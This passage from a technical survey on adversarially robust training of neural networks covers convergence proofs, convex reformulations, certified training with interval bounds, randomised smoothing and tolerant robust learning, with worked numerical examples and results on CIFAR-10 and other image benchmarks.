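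3. Gradient descent on convex losses works even if an opponent changes the loss at every step.
4. Some network close to the starting weights has a low robust loss.

The third step comes from the theory of online learning. Let Lₜ be the average loss on the perturbations that the attack chooses at step t, Wₜ the weights at that step, and W\* any fixed weights close to the start. If Lₜ is convex, its gradients have length at most G, and the step size is η, then

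‖Wₜ₊₁ − W\*‖² ≤ ‖Wₜ − W\*‖² − 2η[Lₜ(Wₜ) − Lₜ(W\*)] + η²G².

So whenever the current network does much worse than W\*, the step moves it closer to W\*, and this cannot go on for ever. Summing the inequality over T steps shows that the average of Lₜ(Wₜ) exceeds the average of Lₜ(W\*) by at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2, where D is the initial distance to W\*. With the best η, this bound is DG/√T. Since no attack increases the loss more than the worst perturbation does, Lₜ(W\*) is at most the robust loss of W\*.

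This argument does not use Danskin's theorem or require the robust loss to fall at every step. It also works for attacks that jump between distant perturbations as the weights change.

The theorem requires widths far too large to be practical. With two trained layers, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹¹ units per layer even if the hidden constant is 1, and halving ε multiplies the width by 128. For one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, Gao and colleagues need a width of only order B⁴/ε² and don't need to limit the weights during training.

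### A robust network near the starting point

The fourth step was the weak point of the 2019 proof. To show that a robust network exists near the initial weights, Gao and colleagues approximated a general function, which takes a width exponential in d in the case they worked out. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) removed this exponential dependence for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, provided the training inputs are far enough apart.

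They scale all inputs to length 1 and assume that any two training inputs are at least δ apart, where δ is more than twice the radius r. They then write down a function that fits the data robustly:

f\*(x) = y₁q(x₁·x) + y₂q(x₂·x) + … + yₙq(xₙ·x).

Here q is a polynomial that is close to 1 if x is within r of the training input xᵢ and close to 0 if x is at least δ − r away, so near each training input only that input's own label counts. For vectors of length 1, the inner product of x and xᵢ is 1 − (distance)²/2, so q has to fall from about 1 to about 0 over an interval of length γ/2, where γ = δ(δ − 2r). A polynomial of degree about (24/γ) ln(48n/ε) can do this.

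A wide enough network can approximate f\* with weights close to their random starting values. In ordinary training, the network has to be almost linear in its weights only at the n training inputs. An adversary can choose any point nearby, so Zhang and colleagues had to prove near-linearity at all allowed inputs at once. They showed that the chance of failure at any one input is at most about e^(−m^(1/3)), up to a constant in the exponent. This is small enough that the total chance of failure over a very fine grid of inputs stays small with m polynomial in d.

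By their main theorem, adversarial training reaches a loss of at most ε against its own attack if the width is at least some polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ). The number of steps is also polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ). These bounds are therefore polynomial only when γ is fixed. For random inputs in high dimension, δ is about 1.22, and with r = 0.05 this makes γ about 1.4. If the two closest images were only 0.2 apart, γ would be 0.02 and the exponent 1/γ would be 50. With n = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, (n/ε)⁵⁰ is about 10²⁸⁵.

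Zhang and colleagues checked 500 random CIFAR-10 images and found that very few had a close neighbour in the training set. A trainer can drop those few and count them as errors. Even so, the proof is far from applying to real networks. It bounds the error of the linear approximation by a constant times B²/m^(1/6), where m is the number of units and B again limits how far the weights move. If B = 10 and the constant is 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 10¹⁸ units.

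### Which perturbations the guarantee covers

Both theorems bound the loss on the perturbations that the training attack finds. They allow an attack that leaves every input unchanged, and then they describe ordinary training. If the attack is PGD, they guarantee that the final network has low loss on the training set when the same PGD procedure perturbs the inputs, but a stronger attack might still find perturbations with high loss. The bound applies to the true robust loss only if the attack always finds the worst perturbation.

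Zhang and colleagues construct a network near the starting weights that has a low loss under the true worst perturbations, so an approximate minimiser exists there. Training with an imperfect attack may still end at a different network. The proof gives no easier way to find the worst perturbation, because a network that is nearly linear in its weights can still be far from linear in its input.

The proofs also do not cover new data. The function f\* memorises the training set, and its value is close to 0 at inputs far from every training example, so it favours neither label there.

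### Robust fitting takes more capacity

Gao and colleagues also proved that robust fitting requires a richer class of models. Some networks with VC dimension of order n log n can fit any labels on any n separate points, but a class that can fit any labels robustly, on any n points more than 2r apart, must have VC dimension of order at least nd.

The factor d has a geometric explanation. Suppose two balls of radius r have opposite labels and almost touch, and d points lie very close to the gap, one a short way along each coordinate axis. For any division of these points into two groups, the balls can be rotated around the gap so that one contains the first group and the other contains the second. A class that can robustly fit every such pair of balls can therefore label the d points in every possible way. Since n training inputs can form n/2 such pairs, this gives nd/2 such points in total.

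For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, nd/2 is about 77 million. A network may need much less capacity than this for a particular data set, since the bound concerns classes that can handle every arrangement of points and labels. But the bound is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust training needs larger networks than ordinary training.

### Turning a ReLU network into a convex problem

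*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) takes a different approach, which removes the local minima. It builds on a reformulation by Pilanci and Ergen for networks with one hidden layer.

Training such a network is not convex because the weights determine which training inputs turn each unit on. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A unit with weights (u₁, u₂) is on for the first if u₁ is positive, for the second if u₂ is positive, and for the third if u₁ + u₂ is positive. Only six of the eight on-off patterns can occur, because a unit that is on for both of the first two inputs is also on for the third, and one that is off for both is also off for the third.

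The reformulation lists all possible patterns in advance. For each pattern i it has two weight vectors, vᵢ for units that add to the output and wᵢ for units that subtract from it. Linear constraints force each vector to produce its own pattern. The output at a training input x is then the sum of (vᵢ − wᵢ)·x over the patterns that are on at x, which is linear in the unknowns. With a convex loss and the usual penalty on large weights, the problem is convex. Its minimum value equals that of the original training problem if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 units are always enough.

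The drawback is the number of patterns. Each training input defines a flat boundary through the origin in the space of possible weights, with the weights that turn a unit on at that input on one side. A pattern corresponds to one of the regions between these boundaries. If the inputs span r′ dimensions (the rank of the data), n boundaries in general position create

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r′−1)]

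regions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 1,000 inputs, this is 2,000 regions at rank 2, about a million at rank 3 and about 5 × 10²¹ at rank 10. Each extra dimension multiplies the count by roughly n/r′ as long as the rank is much smaller than n. The method is therefore polynomial in n at a fixed rank but exponential in the rank.

### The robust version

An adversary who moves an input can switch units on or off, and then the convex formula no longer gives the network's output. Bai and colleagues prevent this with stronger constraints. For perturbations of size at most r in the maximum norm, they require every training input to be on the correct side of each unit's boundary by at least r times the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights, so that no allowed perturbation can switch a unit.

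Within each U(xₖ) the network is now linear, so the formula for the worst perturbation of a linear classifier applies. With the hinge loss, the robust loss on example k is

max(0, 1 − yₖ(θₖ·xₖ) + r‖θₖ‖₁),

where θₖ is the sum of vᵢ − wᵢ over the patterns that are on at example k, and ‖θₖ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. This is convex in the unknowns, and it gives the network's exact robust loss on every training example.

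However, the convex problem excludes every network with a unit that switches inside some perturbation set U(xₖ). A unit's boundary is flat and extends across the whole input space, so with many examples it may be unable to pass between two perturbation sets without cutting a third. Because these networks are excluded, the optimum of the convex problem is only an upper bound on the lowest robust empirical risk, with the weight penalty included in both.

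In practice, Bai and colleagues use a random sample of the patterns. They prove how large the sample must be to make it unlikely that one more random pattern would reduce the loss. For 600 examples, sampling about 12,000 patterns ensures, with probability at least 90%, that another random pattern has at most a 10% chance of reducing the loss. This guarantee does not bound the distance to the true optimum, because a pattern that random sampling almost never finds could still reduce the loss substantially.

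The robust version was tested on 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, each reduced to 147 numbers. If these data had full rank and were in general position, they would have more than 10¹⁴⁰ patterns, and the experiment used 36. The networks, with at most 72 units, reached a lower training objective than networks trained with PGD, and were more accurate on both clean and attacked images. PGD training sometimes oscillated. So on this small problem, PGD training stopped well short of the best attainable robust loss.

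A lower training loss does not always improve accuracy on new data. In a test of ordinary training on MNIST images of the digits 2 and 8, a general-purpose solver reduced the training loss to 1.1 and reached a test accuracy of 71%. Stopping a faster convex method early left a training loss of 223 but gave a test accuracy of 98.9%. Ordinary gradient descent reached about the same test accuracy with a training loss of 422.

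### An exact method for quadratic activations

For one kind of network, robust training has an exact convex formulation of polynomial size. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) replaces the ReLU function with the quadratic 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47, which roughly approximates it. A network with one hidden layer of such units is a quadratic function of its input, so its worst perturbation in the Euclidean norm is easy to find, as it is for other quadratic classifiers.

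The method relies on the S-procedure. If a network's margin is 1 − z² after a single number is perturbed by z, with |z| at most r, then the lowest margin is 1 − r², at z = ±r. We can prove this without a search by adding λ(z² − r²) to the margin, where λ is at least 0. This term is never positive for allowed z, so any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. With λ = 1, the sum is 1 − r² for every z, so the bound is exact. The S-procedure states that a λ giving an exact bound always exists for one quadratic on a Euclidean ball.

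Kuelbs and colleagues add one such λ per training example to the training problem, which gives a semidefinite program whose main unknowns are two (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrices. This program has the same optimum as the original robust problem, which uses the hinge loss and penalises the output weights, provided the network has enough units. 2(d + 1) units are always enough. So for these networks, the answer to Bastounis and colleagues' question about efficient algorithms is yes. This does not conflict with the hardness of robustly learning quadratic classifiers, because the hardness result uses the maximum norm and counts errors.

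The exact solver has been tried only on small problems. Kuelbs and colleagues used it on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset, which has nine inputs, and the Ionosphere dataset, which has 34. Each dataset has a few hundred examples.

| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the largest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | Ordinary | 99.3% | 15.0% |
| Breast Cancer | Robust | 99.3% | 76.4% |
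| Ionosphere | Ordinary | 83.1% | 52.1% |
| Ionosphere | Robust | 80.3% | 64.8% |

The attack took a single gradient step in the maximum norm, so a better attack might lower these figures.

For CIFAR-10, Kuelbs and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, using the gradient method Adam instead of an exact solver. The quadratic version, trained on 1% of the images, kept 30.8% accuracy at radius 8, compared with 17.0% for the original network. A ReLU version trained on all the images kept 40.1%. The PGD attack was probably weak, since PGD usually reduces an ordinary ResNet's accuracy to almost zero. The retrained layers also learned to withstand changes in the features computed by the earlier layers, which differ from changes in the pixels.

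### Ordinary training can prefer fragile networks

Ordinary gradient training can fail to find a robust network even when one exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They assumed that the training inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random inputs in high dimension are.

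A robust network for such data has a separate unit for each training example, which is off at all the others. Changing the network's answer on any example then takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. But gradient descent favours small weights. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent with infinitely small steps classifies all the data correctly under the logistic loss, the direction of its weights converges to a stationary point of the problem of making the weights as small as possible while keeping every margin at least 1. Vardi and colleagues proved that no such stationary point gives a robust network.

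For example, suppose 1,000 inputs in 3,000 dimensions are exactly perpendicular, with half labelled positive and half negative. Two shared units can classify them all. The first unit's weights are the sum of the positive inputs divided by 3,000, and the second's are the same for the negative inputs. The network outputs the first unit's value minus the second's, which is 1 at every positive input and −1 at every negative one. With the best scaling between layers, the squared length of all its weights is about 1.6, compared with about 2,000 for the network with one unit per example.

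However, because the inputs share units, a single perturbation can cause errors on many of them. Let z be the sum of all inputs, each multiplied by its label, divided by n. Subtracting z from any positive input lowers the first unit's value from 1 to 1/2 and raises the second's from 0 to 1/2, so the output drops to 0. Subtracting a slightly larger multiple of z changes the label. The length of z is √(d/n), or about 1.7, while the network with one unit per example withstands perturbations of length up to about 13.7.

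The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as the training loss reaches zero. The same vector, up to its sign, changes the label of every training example, and it depends only on the data. This may help explain why real adversarial perturbations often work on many images and on networks other than the one they were made for. The proof requires either that n is at most about d divided by the largest inner product between two inputs, or that only a limited number of examples have the smallest margin. In experiments, the same perturbation still changed almost all the labels when n was much larger than d.

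Later results are mixed. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reports that Frei and colleagues and Melamed and colleagues found further settings in which gradient training tends to produce networks that are less robust than they could be. But Min and Vidal proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps finds robust networks when the activation function is modified and the data are clustered.

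Smorodinsky and colleagues themselves show that even when ordinary training heads for the most robust network, it can take too long to get there. Their network has two ReLU units, and its data are the points −1 and 1 with opposite labels. The ideal decision boundary is at 0. Once each unit responds to only one of the points, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the units' weights and b₁ and b₂ their constant terms. During training the numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator keeps growing, but each step adds an amount proportional to the remaining loss, so after t steps it is only about ln t. If the constant is 1 and the step size is counted as 1, the boundary comes within 0.1 of the ideal after about 22,000 steps, within 0.05 after about 500 million, and within 0.01 after about 10⁴³.

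They argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since a larger network could contain this small one, but they have not proved this.

All these results concern ordinary training, so they support using adversarial training and don't show that it fails. In the two-point example, suppose the boundary is at 0.3 and the adversary can move inputs by 0.9. The adversary can then move the point 1 to 0.1, where the network misclassifies it and the loss is large. Adversarial training would therefore correct the boundary without waiting for the slow drift.

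### What clustered losses can rule out

Outside these special cases, the evidence that adversarial training solves the robust training problem is experimental. For example, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the resulting losses were tightly clustered.

They granted that PGD might miss isolated higher peaks, but these peaks need not look narrow. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose PGD reaches a much higher peak from every starting point in a smaller cube inside U(x) whose sides are 98% as long. That cube occupies only 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the volume of U(x), or about one part in eight million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 random starts in their experiment lands in it is about 1.3%.

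Real regions of attraction need not be cubes, and attackers can search in other ways. Exact verification on small networks shows that the best of several good attacks usually finds an adversarial example almost as close as the nearest one. But PGD can miss higher maxima, since the semidefinite attack of Awasthi and colleagues often succeeded where PGD had failed.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that during adversarial training, a network can keep improving on the training set while getting worse on new images. In a CIFAR-10 run at radius 8, robust test error fell to about 43% soon after the first reduction in the step size, then rose to about 51% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling throughout. Stopping training when robust test error was lowest matched the gains of nearly all the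 improvements to adversarial training published by then.

Accuracy under attack has since risen substantially. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports about 74% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from larger networks and millions of computer-generated training images. Accuracy without attacks is close to 100%, so the remaining gap is large. The paper predicts that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% with further scaling. It also finds that people reach only about 90% on the attacked images, because some perturbations make the picture itself ambiguous.

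### Whether optimisation is the practical obstacle

Robust overfitting may suggest that optimisation is not the problem. If robust training error is nearly zero, training has come close to the lowest possible value, and the remaining difficulty is with new data. Gao and colleagues likewise observed that greater capacity improves training loss much more than robustness on new inputs.

However, the measured training error is only a lower bound on the true one. Training may have made the network resistant to one attack at the training points without removing all the nearby errors. The measured test error is also a lower bound, which limits how much of the gap missed training errors could explain. Suppose an attack finds errors on 10% of training images and 51% of test images. The true test error is then at least 51%, so for the two true errors to be equal, the attack would have to miss errors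 on at least another 41% of the training images. This is unlikely if stronger attacks find few more errors on the training set. So for large networks on CIFAR-10, generalisation is probably the bigger obstacle, and a better optimiser of the same training objective would not remove it.

The choice of algorithm still matters, because many networks may have almost the same robust training loss but very different robustness on new data, and the algorithm determines which one training finds. A vote over several robust minimisers can also do better than any one of them.

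Optimisation may be an obstacle for smaller networks. The convex method of Bai and colleagues found better solutions than PGD training, at least on 600 small images. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks produces accurate classifiers. A constant answer might be the best robust solution that such a small network can represent, or training might have missed a better one, and we cannot tell which from the measured loss alone.

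## Easier objectives put in place of the robust one

Adversarial training keeps the robust objective but can underestimate it, because an attack may miss the worst perturbation. A trainer can instead minimise an objective that can be computed reliably. This helps only if a good solution to the new problem also comes with a guarantee on its robust risk.

### Bounding the loss from above

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces the search for a worst perturbation with arithmetic on ranges. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units,

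h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and suppose its margin for the right label is 3.5 − h₁ − h₂. The input is (0, 0), and the adversary may change each coordinate by up to 1.

1. Both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2.
2. Each unit's output therefore lies between 0 and 2.
3. The margin lies between 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 and 3.5.

The network is robust, since its lowest margin is 1.5, for example at (1, 1). The intervals don't prove this, because the lower end is negative. They include the case where both units reach 2 together, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once.

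A linear relaxation preserves information about how each unit depends on the input. For s between −2 and 2, max(0, s) is at most (s + 2)/2, the straight line joining its values at the two endpoints. Adding these bounds for the two units gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which proves robustness.

A semidefinite relaxation gives an even tighter bound. It describes a unit h with input s by the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h(h − s) = 0, then replaces products of numbers with inner products of vectors, as in the attack of Awasthi and colleagues. In this example, h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 + √2 under the relaxation, so the margin is at least 1.09.

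Tighter bounds take longer to compute. Interval bounds take about as long as two ordinary evaluations of the network, while exact verification is coNP-complete. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tests a method whose strength lies between linear and semidefinite relaxations. On 200 CIFAR-10 images and a network trained to be easy to verify, it proved robustness at radius 1 (on the 0-to-255 pixel scale) for 50% of the images. The PGD attack found no adversarial example for 51%, so the true figure is between 50% and 51%. On CIFAR-10 the method took about 305 seconds per image, compared with 120 for the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, which proved robustness for 49%.

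### Training on the bound

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences obtained by subtracting each other class's output from the correct class's output, and it rises as they shrink. Replacing these differences with lower bounds therefore gives an upper bound on the robust loss. As before, a low average of this upper bound over the sample shows that we have an approximate minimiser, but a high average doesn't rule one out.

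The interval bound makes only the inner maximisation easier. At radius 0 the bound equals the ordinary training loss, so minimising it over the weights is still non-convex and, in the worst case, at least as hard as ordinary training.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that training with linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with intervals, even though they give tighter bounds. They cite two explanations. The first is that tighter relaxations can make the objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. For example, one common method bounds a ReLU unit from below by either 0 or its input, whichever fits better, and the bound jumps when a small change in the weights reverses that choice. The second is that interval training produces networks on which interval bounds are unusually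 tight. A bound's looseness on the networks that training can reach therefore matters more than its looseness on a typical network.

Interval training still costs a lot of accuracy on clean images. The best recent methods for ReLU networks blend the two kinds of estimate, for instance by minimising

(1 − α) × (loss under a PGD attack) + α × (interval bound).

The first term is a lower bound on the robust loss and the second is an upper bound, so the blend is no longer a bound in either direction. A verifier has to certify the network after training. Melis and colleagues replace the first term with one that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". When they lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on small ImageNet images, certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply.

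Their CIFAR-10 results, from June 2026, are among the best published. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right answer throughout U(x).

| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Adversarial (the teacher) | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2 | Intervals only | 67.5% | – | 56.0% |
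| 2 | Intervals and teacher | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8 | Adversarial (the teacher) | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| 8 | Intervals only | 48.5% | – | 35.3% |
| 8 | Intervals and teacher | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| 8 | SortNet | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |

The verifier proved nothing for the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the zeros do not show that the teachers are fragile. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gave a verifier up to 600 seconds for each of 500 images and certified 1.2% of them for a similar teacher at radius 2 and none at radius 8.

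For the networks trained with both intervals and a teacher, certified accuracy is close to accuracy under attack. At radius 8 the gap is less than one percentage point, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by almost nothing. The larger loss comes from the network that training selects. The certifiable network has the same architecture as its teacher, but its accuracy is about 20 points lower on clean inputs and 5 points lower under attack.

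SortNet obtains its certificates differently, from a design in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the right class leads by 0.1, the adversary must change some pixel by at least 0.05 to close the gap. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that networks with such limits provide a certificate with a single evaluation.

Similar designs work well in the Euclidean norm. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists an earlier network, trained with extra generated images, that certifies 76.8% of CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 and 53.3% at 108/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1. These radii are smaller than they look beside those in the table, because the largest cube that fits inside the Euclidean ball of radius 108/255 has radius 1.9/255.

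### Networks that intervals describe accurately

Networks with tight interval bounds can represent good classifiers, even though certified accuracy is low. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proved that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set, and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose lower and upper interval bounds on any box of inputs are within δ of the lowest and highest values of f on that box.

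The construction divides the range of f into thin horizontal slices. For each slice, a subnetwork outputs about 1 where f is above the slice and about 0 where it is below, and adding up the slices gives an approximation of f. If f runs from l to u on some box, interval arithmetic can prove that the subnetworks for slices well below l output 1 and that those for slices well above u output 0. For the slices in between, the intervals run from 0 to 1, which adds no slack because f crosses those slices within the box, so only the slices next to l and u cause errors.

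In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the theorem to most common activation functions. So whenever a continuous robust classifier exists, some network approximates it closely and can be proved robust with simple interval arithmetic.

Both proofs assume exact real numbers, which computers do not use. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version for floating-point arithmetic. For any function on the cube from −1 to 1, continuous or not, some floating-point network has interval bounds that exactly match the range of the rounded function on every box. This holds even if the activation function is the identity. Over the real numbers such a network could compute only affine functions, but rounding after each addition and multiplication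 makes it non-linear.

These theorems do not show that the network can be found efficiently. The construction for real numbers needs a separate piece for each cell of a grid, and a grid with only two cells per side has 2³⁰⁷² cells for a CIFAR-10 image. Wang and colleagues also showed that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can convert every network into an equivalent one with accurate intervals. Interval arithmetic on the converted network would give the range of the original, and for outputs between 0 and 1, estimating that range to within any δ below 1/2 is NP-hard, by an argument like the earlier one with 3-SAT. With δ = 1/2 the task is trivial, because 1/2 is always a good enough answer.

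Wang and colleagues conclude that building a provably robust network is hard even for someone who already has a robust one. Their proof does not seem to establish this, because it needs a conversion that works on every network, including fragile ones. A method restricted to networks that are already robust might be easier.

### Charging the adversary for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, removed the hard limit on the perturbation and made the adversary pay for distance instead. In one version, the penalised loss is

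φ(θ, x) = the maximum over z of [ ℓ(θ, z, y) − (λ/2)‖z − x‖² ],

with Euclidean distance and a price λ. The formula comes from a problem in which the adversary may shift the whole data distribution by a limited Wasserstein distance, which measures the average cost of moving one distribution onto another. Such an adversary can move a few examples a long way and leave the rest alone.

A large enough penalty makes the inner problem easy. Suppose the second derivative of the loss in z is at most L in every direction. Subtracting the penalty (λ/2)‖z − x‖², whose second derivative is λ in every direction, lowers this bound to L − λ. If λ is greater than L, the difference is strongly concave in z and has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Gradient methods can therefore reach a stationary point of the average penalised loss at the rates known for concave inner problems, although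 the problem in θ remains non-convex.

The same condition keeps the perturbations small. At the peak, the gradient of the loss equals λ(z − x). If the length of that gradient never exceeds G, the adversary moves at most G/λ, which is less than G/L.

The penalised loss φ also gives an upper bound on the robust loss. The penalty is at most λr²/2 for any z within distance r of x, so the robust loss at radius r is at most φ + λr²/2. This bound holds for every r and can be computed when λ is at least L.

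For example, let the loss be 1 + sin(10z) with x = 0. Its slope is at most 10 and its second derivative at most 100. With λ = 100, the lowest penalty weight for which the calculation guarantees concavity, the adversary stops at z = 0.074, where the loss is 1.67, and the bound is exact at r = 0.074. The loss reaches its maximum of 2 at z = 0.157, but the bound at that radius is 2.63. A lower penalty weight would let the adversary move further, but a single peak would no longer be guaranteed.

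No finite L exists for ReLU networks. For deep networks with smooth activation functions, the provable values of L are usually very large, so the guarantee covers only tiny perturbations.

### Averaging over random perturbations

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier as well as the objective. Given any classifier f, the smoothed classifier returns the class that f outputs most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x. Training minimises the ordinary loss on noisy inputs, so it needs no inner maximisation.

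If f chooses the top class with probability p > 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within Euclidean distance

σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. To see why, suppose the adversary shifts x by a distance s. The top class loses the most probability if f's decision boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the shift. In that case p falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above 1/2 until s reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

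A program can estimate a lower bound on p for a neural network by sampling, though it cannot compute p exactly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) used σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, with a 0.1% chance of error per certificate. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.9993, which limits the radius to 0.80. Doubling that radius at the same noise level would take about 90 billion copies. More noise also extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

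The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not f, and does not show how close that classifier's robust risk is to the lowest attainable. The Euclidean radius does not depend explicitly on d, but the largest cube that fits inside a ball of fixed radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. For CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.80 covers all changes of up to 3.7 per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale, below the usual limit of 8.

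Probabilistic robustness keeps the original classifier but weakens the requirement, allowing it to be wrong at x on at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations in U(x). Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats this as a way to balance average and worst-case performance. Random sampling can estimate the fraction the classifier gets wrong to within 0.01, with 99.9% confidence, from about 38,000 perturbations in any dimension.

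Robustness to most random perturbations gives little protection against an adversary who searches for a harmful one. Consider a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of equal size. A random point of the cube of radius r typically changes its margin by r‖w‖/√3, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights, while the worst corner changes it by r‖w‖√3072. If the margin is five times the typical change, only about 3 random perturbations in 10 million cause an error, but an adversary can cause one within a radius of about r/19. For a fixed ρ, the ratio of r to the radius the adversary needs grows in proportion to √d.

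### Competing with a weaker benchmark

The last relaxation weakens the benchmark. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022, *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*) require the learner's robust risk at radius r to be at most ε above the lowest robust risk in the class at a larger radius, (1 + t)r. They argue that a small tolerance t matters little because nobody knows the right radius precisely.

An ordinary learner is then enough. The method replaces each training input with one random point within distance (1 + t)r of it and runs the learner once on the result. To label a new input, it takes a majority vote of the learned predictor's labels at random points within tr of that input. The method requires that some member of the class have robust risk 0 at radius (1 + t)r.

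The proof compares volumes. Let z be any point within r of x. The small ball of radius tr around z lies inside the large ball of radius (1 + t)r around x, and in d dimensions it fills a fraction (t/(1 + t))ᵈ of the large ball. If the learned classifier is wrong on less than a third of that fraction of the large ball, it is wrong on less than a third of every such small ball, so every vote is right.

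Without tolerance, the method can fail even on a line. Suppose the inputs are −1 and 1 with opposite labels, and the adversary can move them by any distance below 1. Only a threshold at exactly 0 is robust, and random points almost never identify it. If the adversary can move them by at most 0.9, any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 is robust.

The ordinary learner must have very low error, so the number of examples grows like (1 + 1/t)ᵈ. With t = 0.1 and d = 10, this factor is about 26 billion. A second algorithm in the same paper combines boosting with smoothing and needs only about v·d·log(1 + 1/t)/ε² examples, even in the agnostic case.

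Tolerance can also make a single robust minimiser work. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) showed that without tolerance every proper learner can fail, even for halfspaces whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin. Their proof uses contrived perturbation sets cut from a sphere just beyond that distance. They also proved that a tolerant version of robust empirical risk minimisation works for any perturbation sets of limited size if the class has finite VC dimension and is regular. Regularity means roughly that every point lies in some ball on which the classifier gives one label, which excludes classifiers with very thin spikes or bands.

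Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, removed the regularity condition. When some member of the class has robust risk 0 at the larger radius, their learner calls an RERM routine once at that radius and smooths the result with a local vote. The number of examples it needs grows linearly with v, d and log(1/t). The vote makes the learner improper. Improper learning is unavoidable in general, as they show with classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn with tolerance, even when the perturbation sets are Euclidean balls.

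Tolerance was originally attractive partly because it reduced the number of examples needed. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* weakens that argument by showing that bagging needs only about v/ε examples without tolerance. The remaining advantage of tolerance is computational, because the tolerant learner calls the RERM routine once and does some sampling at prediction time, while bagging calls the routine about v* times.

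Tolerance also removes the obstacle to computability at radii where the lowest robust empirical risk jumps. Given measurements of every input accurate to within tr/2, an algorithm can train on balls of radius (1 + t/2)r around the measured inputs. These contain the balls of radius r around the true inputs and lie inside the balls of radius (1 + t)r around them. For a fixed architecture, squared loss and any r above 0, Tarski's procedure can find an approximate minimiser for the measured data. This minimiser's robust empirical risk at radius r is at most ε above the lowest possible at radius (1 + t)r.

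The same jumps can make the guarantee empty. In the earlier example of four points in the plane, a straight line has robust risk 0 at r = 0.95. With t = 0.1, the benchmark radius is 1.045. At that radius the squares overlap and every classifier has robust risk at least 1/2, so a tolerant learner may meet its guarantee while failing on half the data.

Tolerance does not make every task efficiently solvable either. If one-way functions exist, the secret-key task remains infeasible, because its robust classifier withstands many flips while the adversary needs only one.
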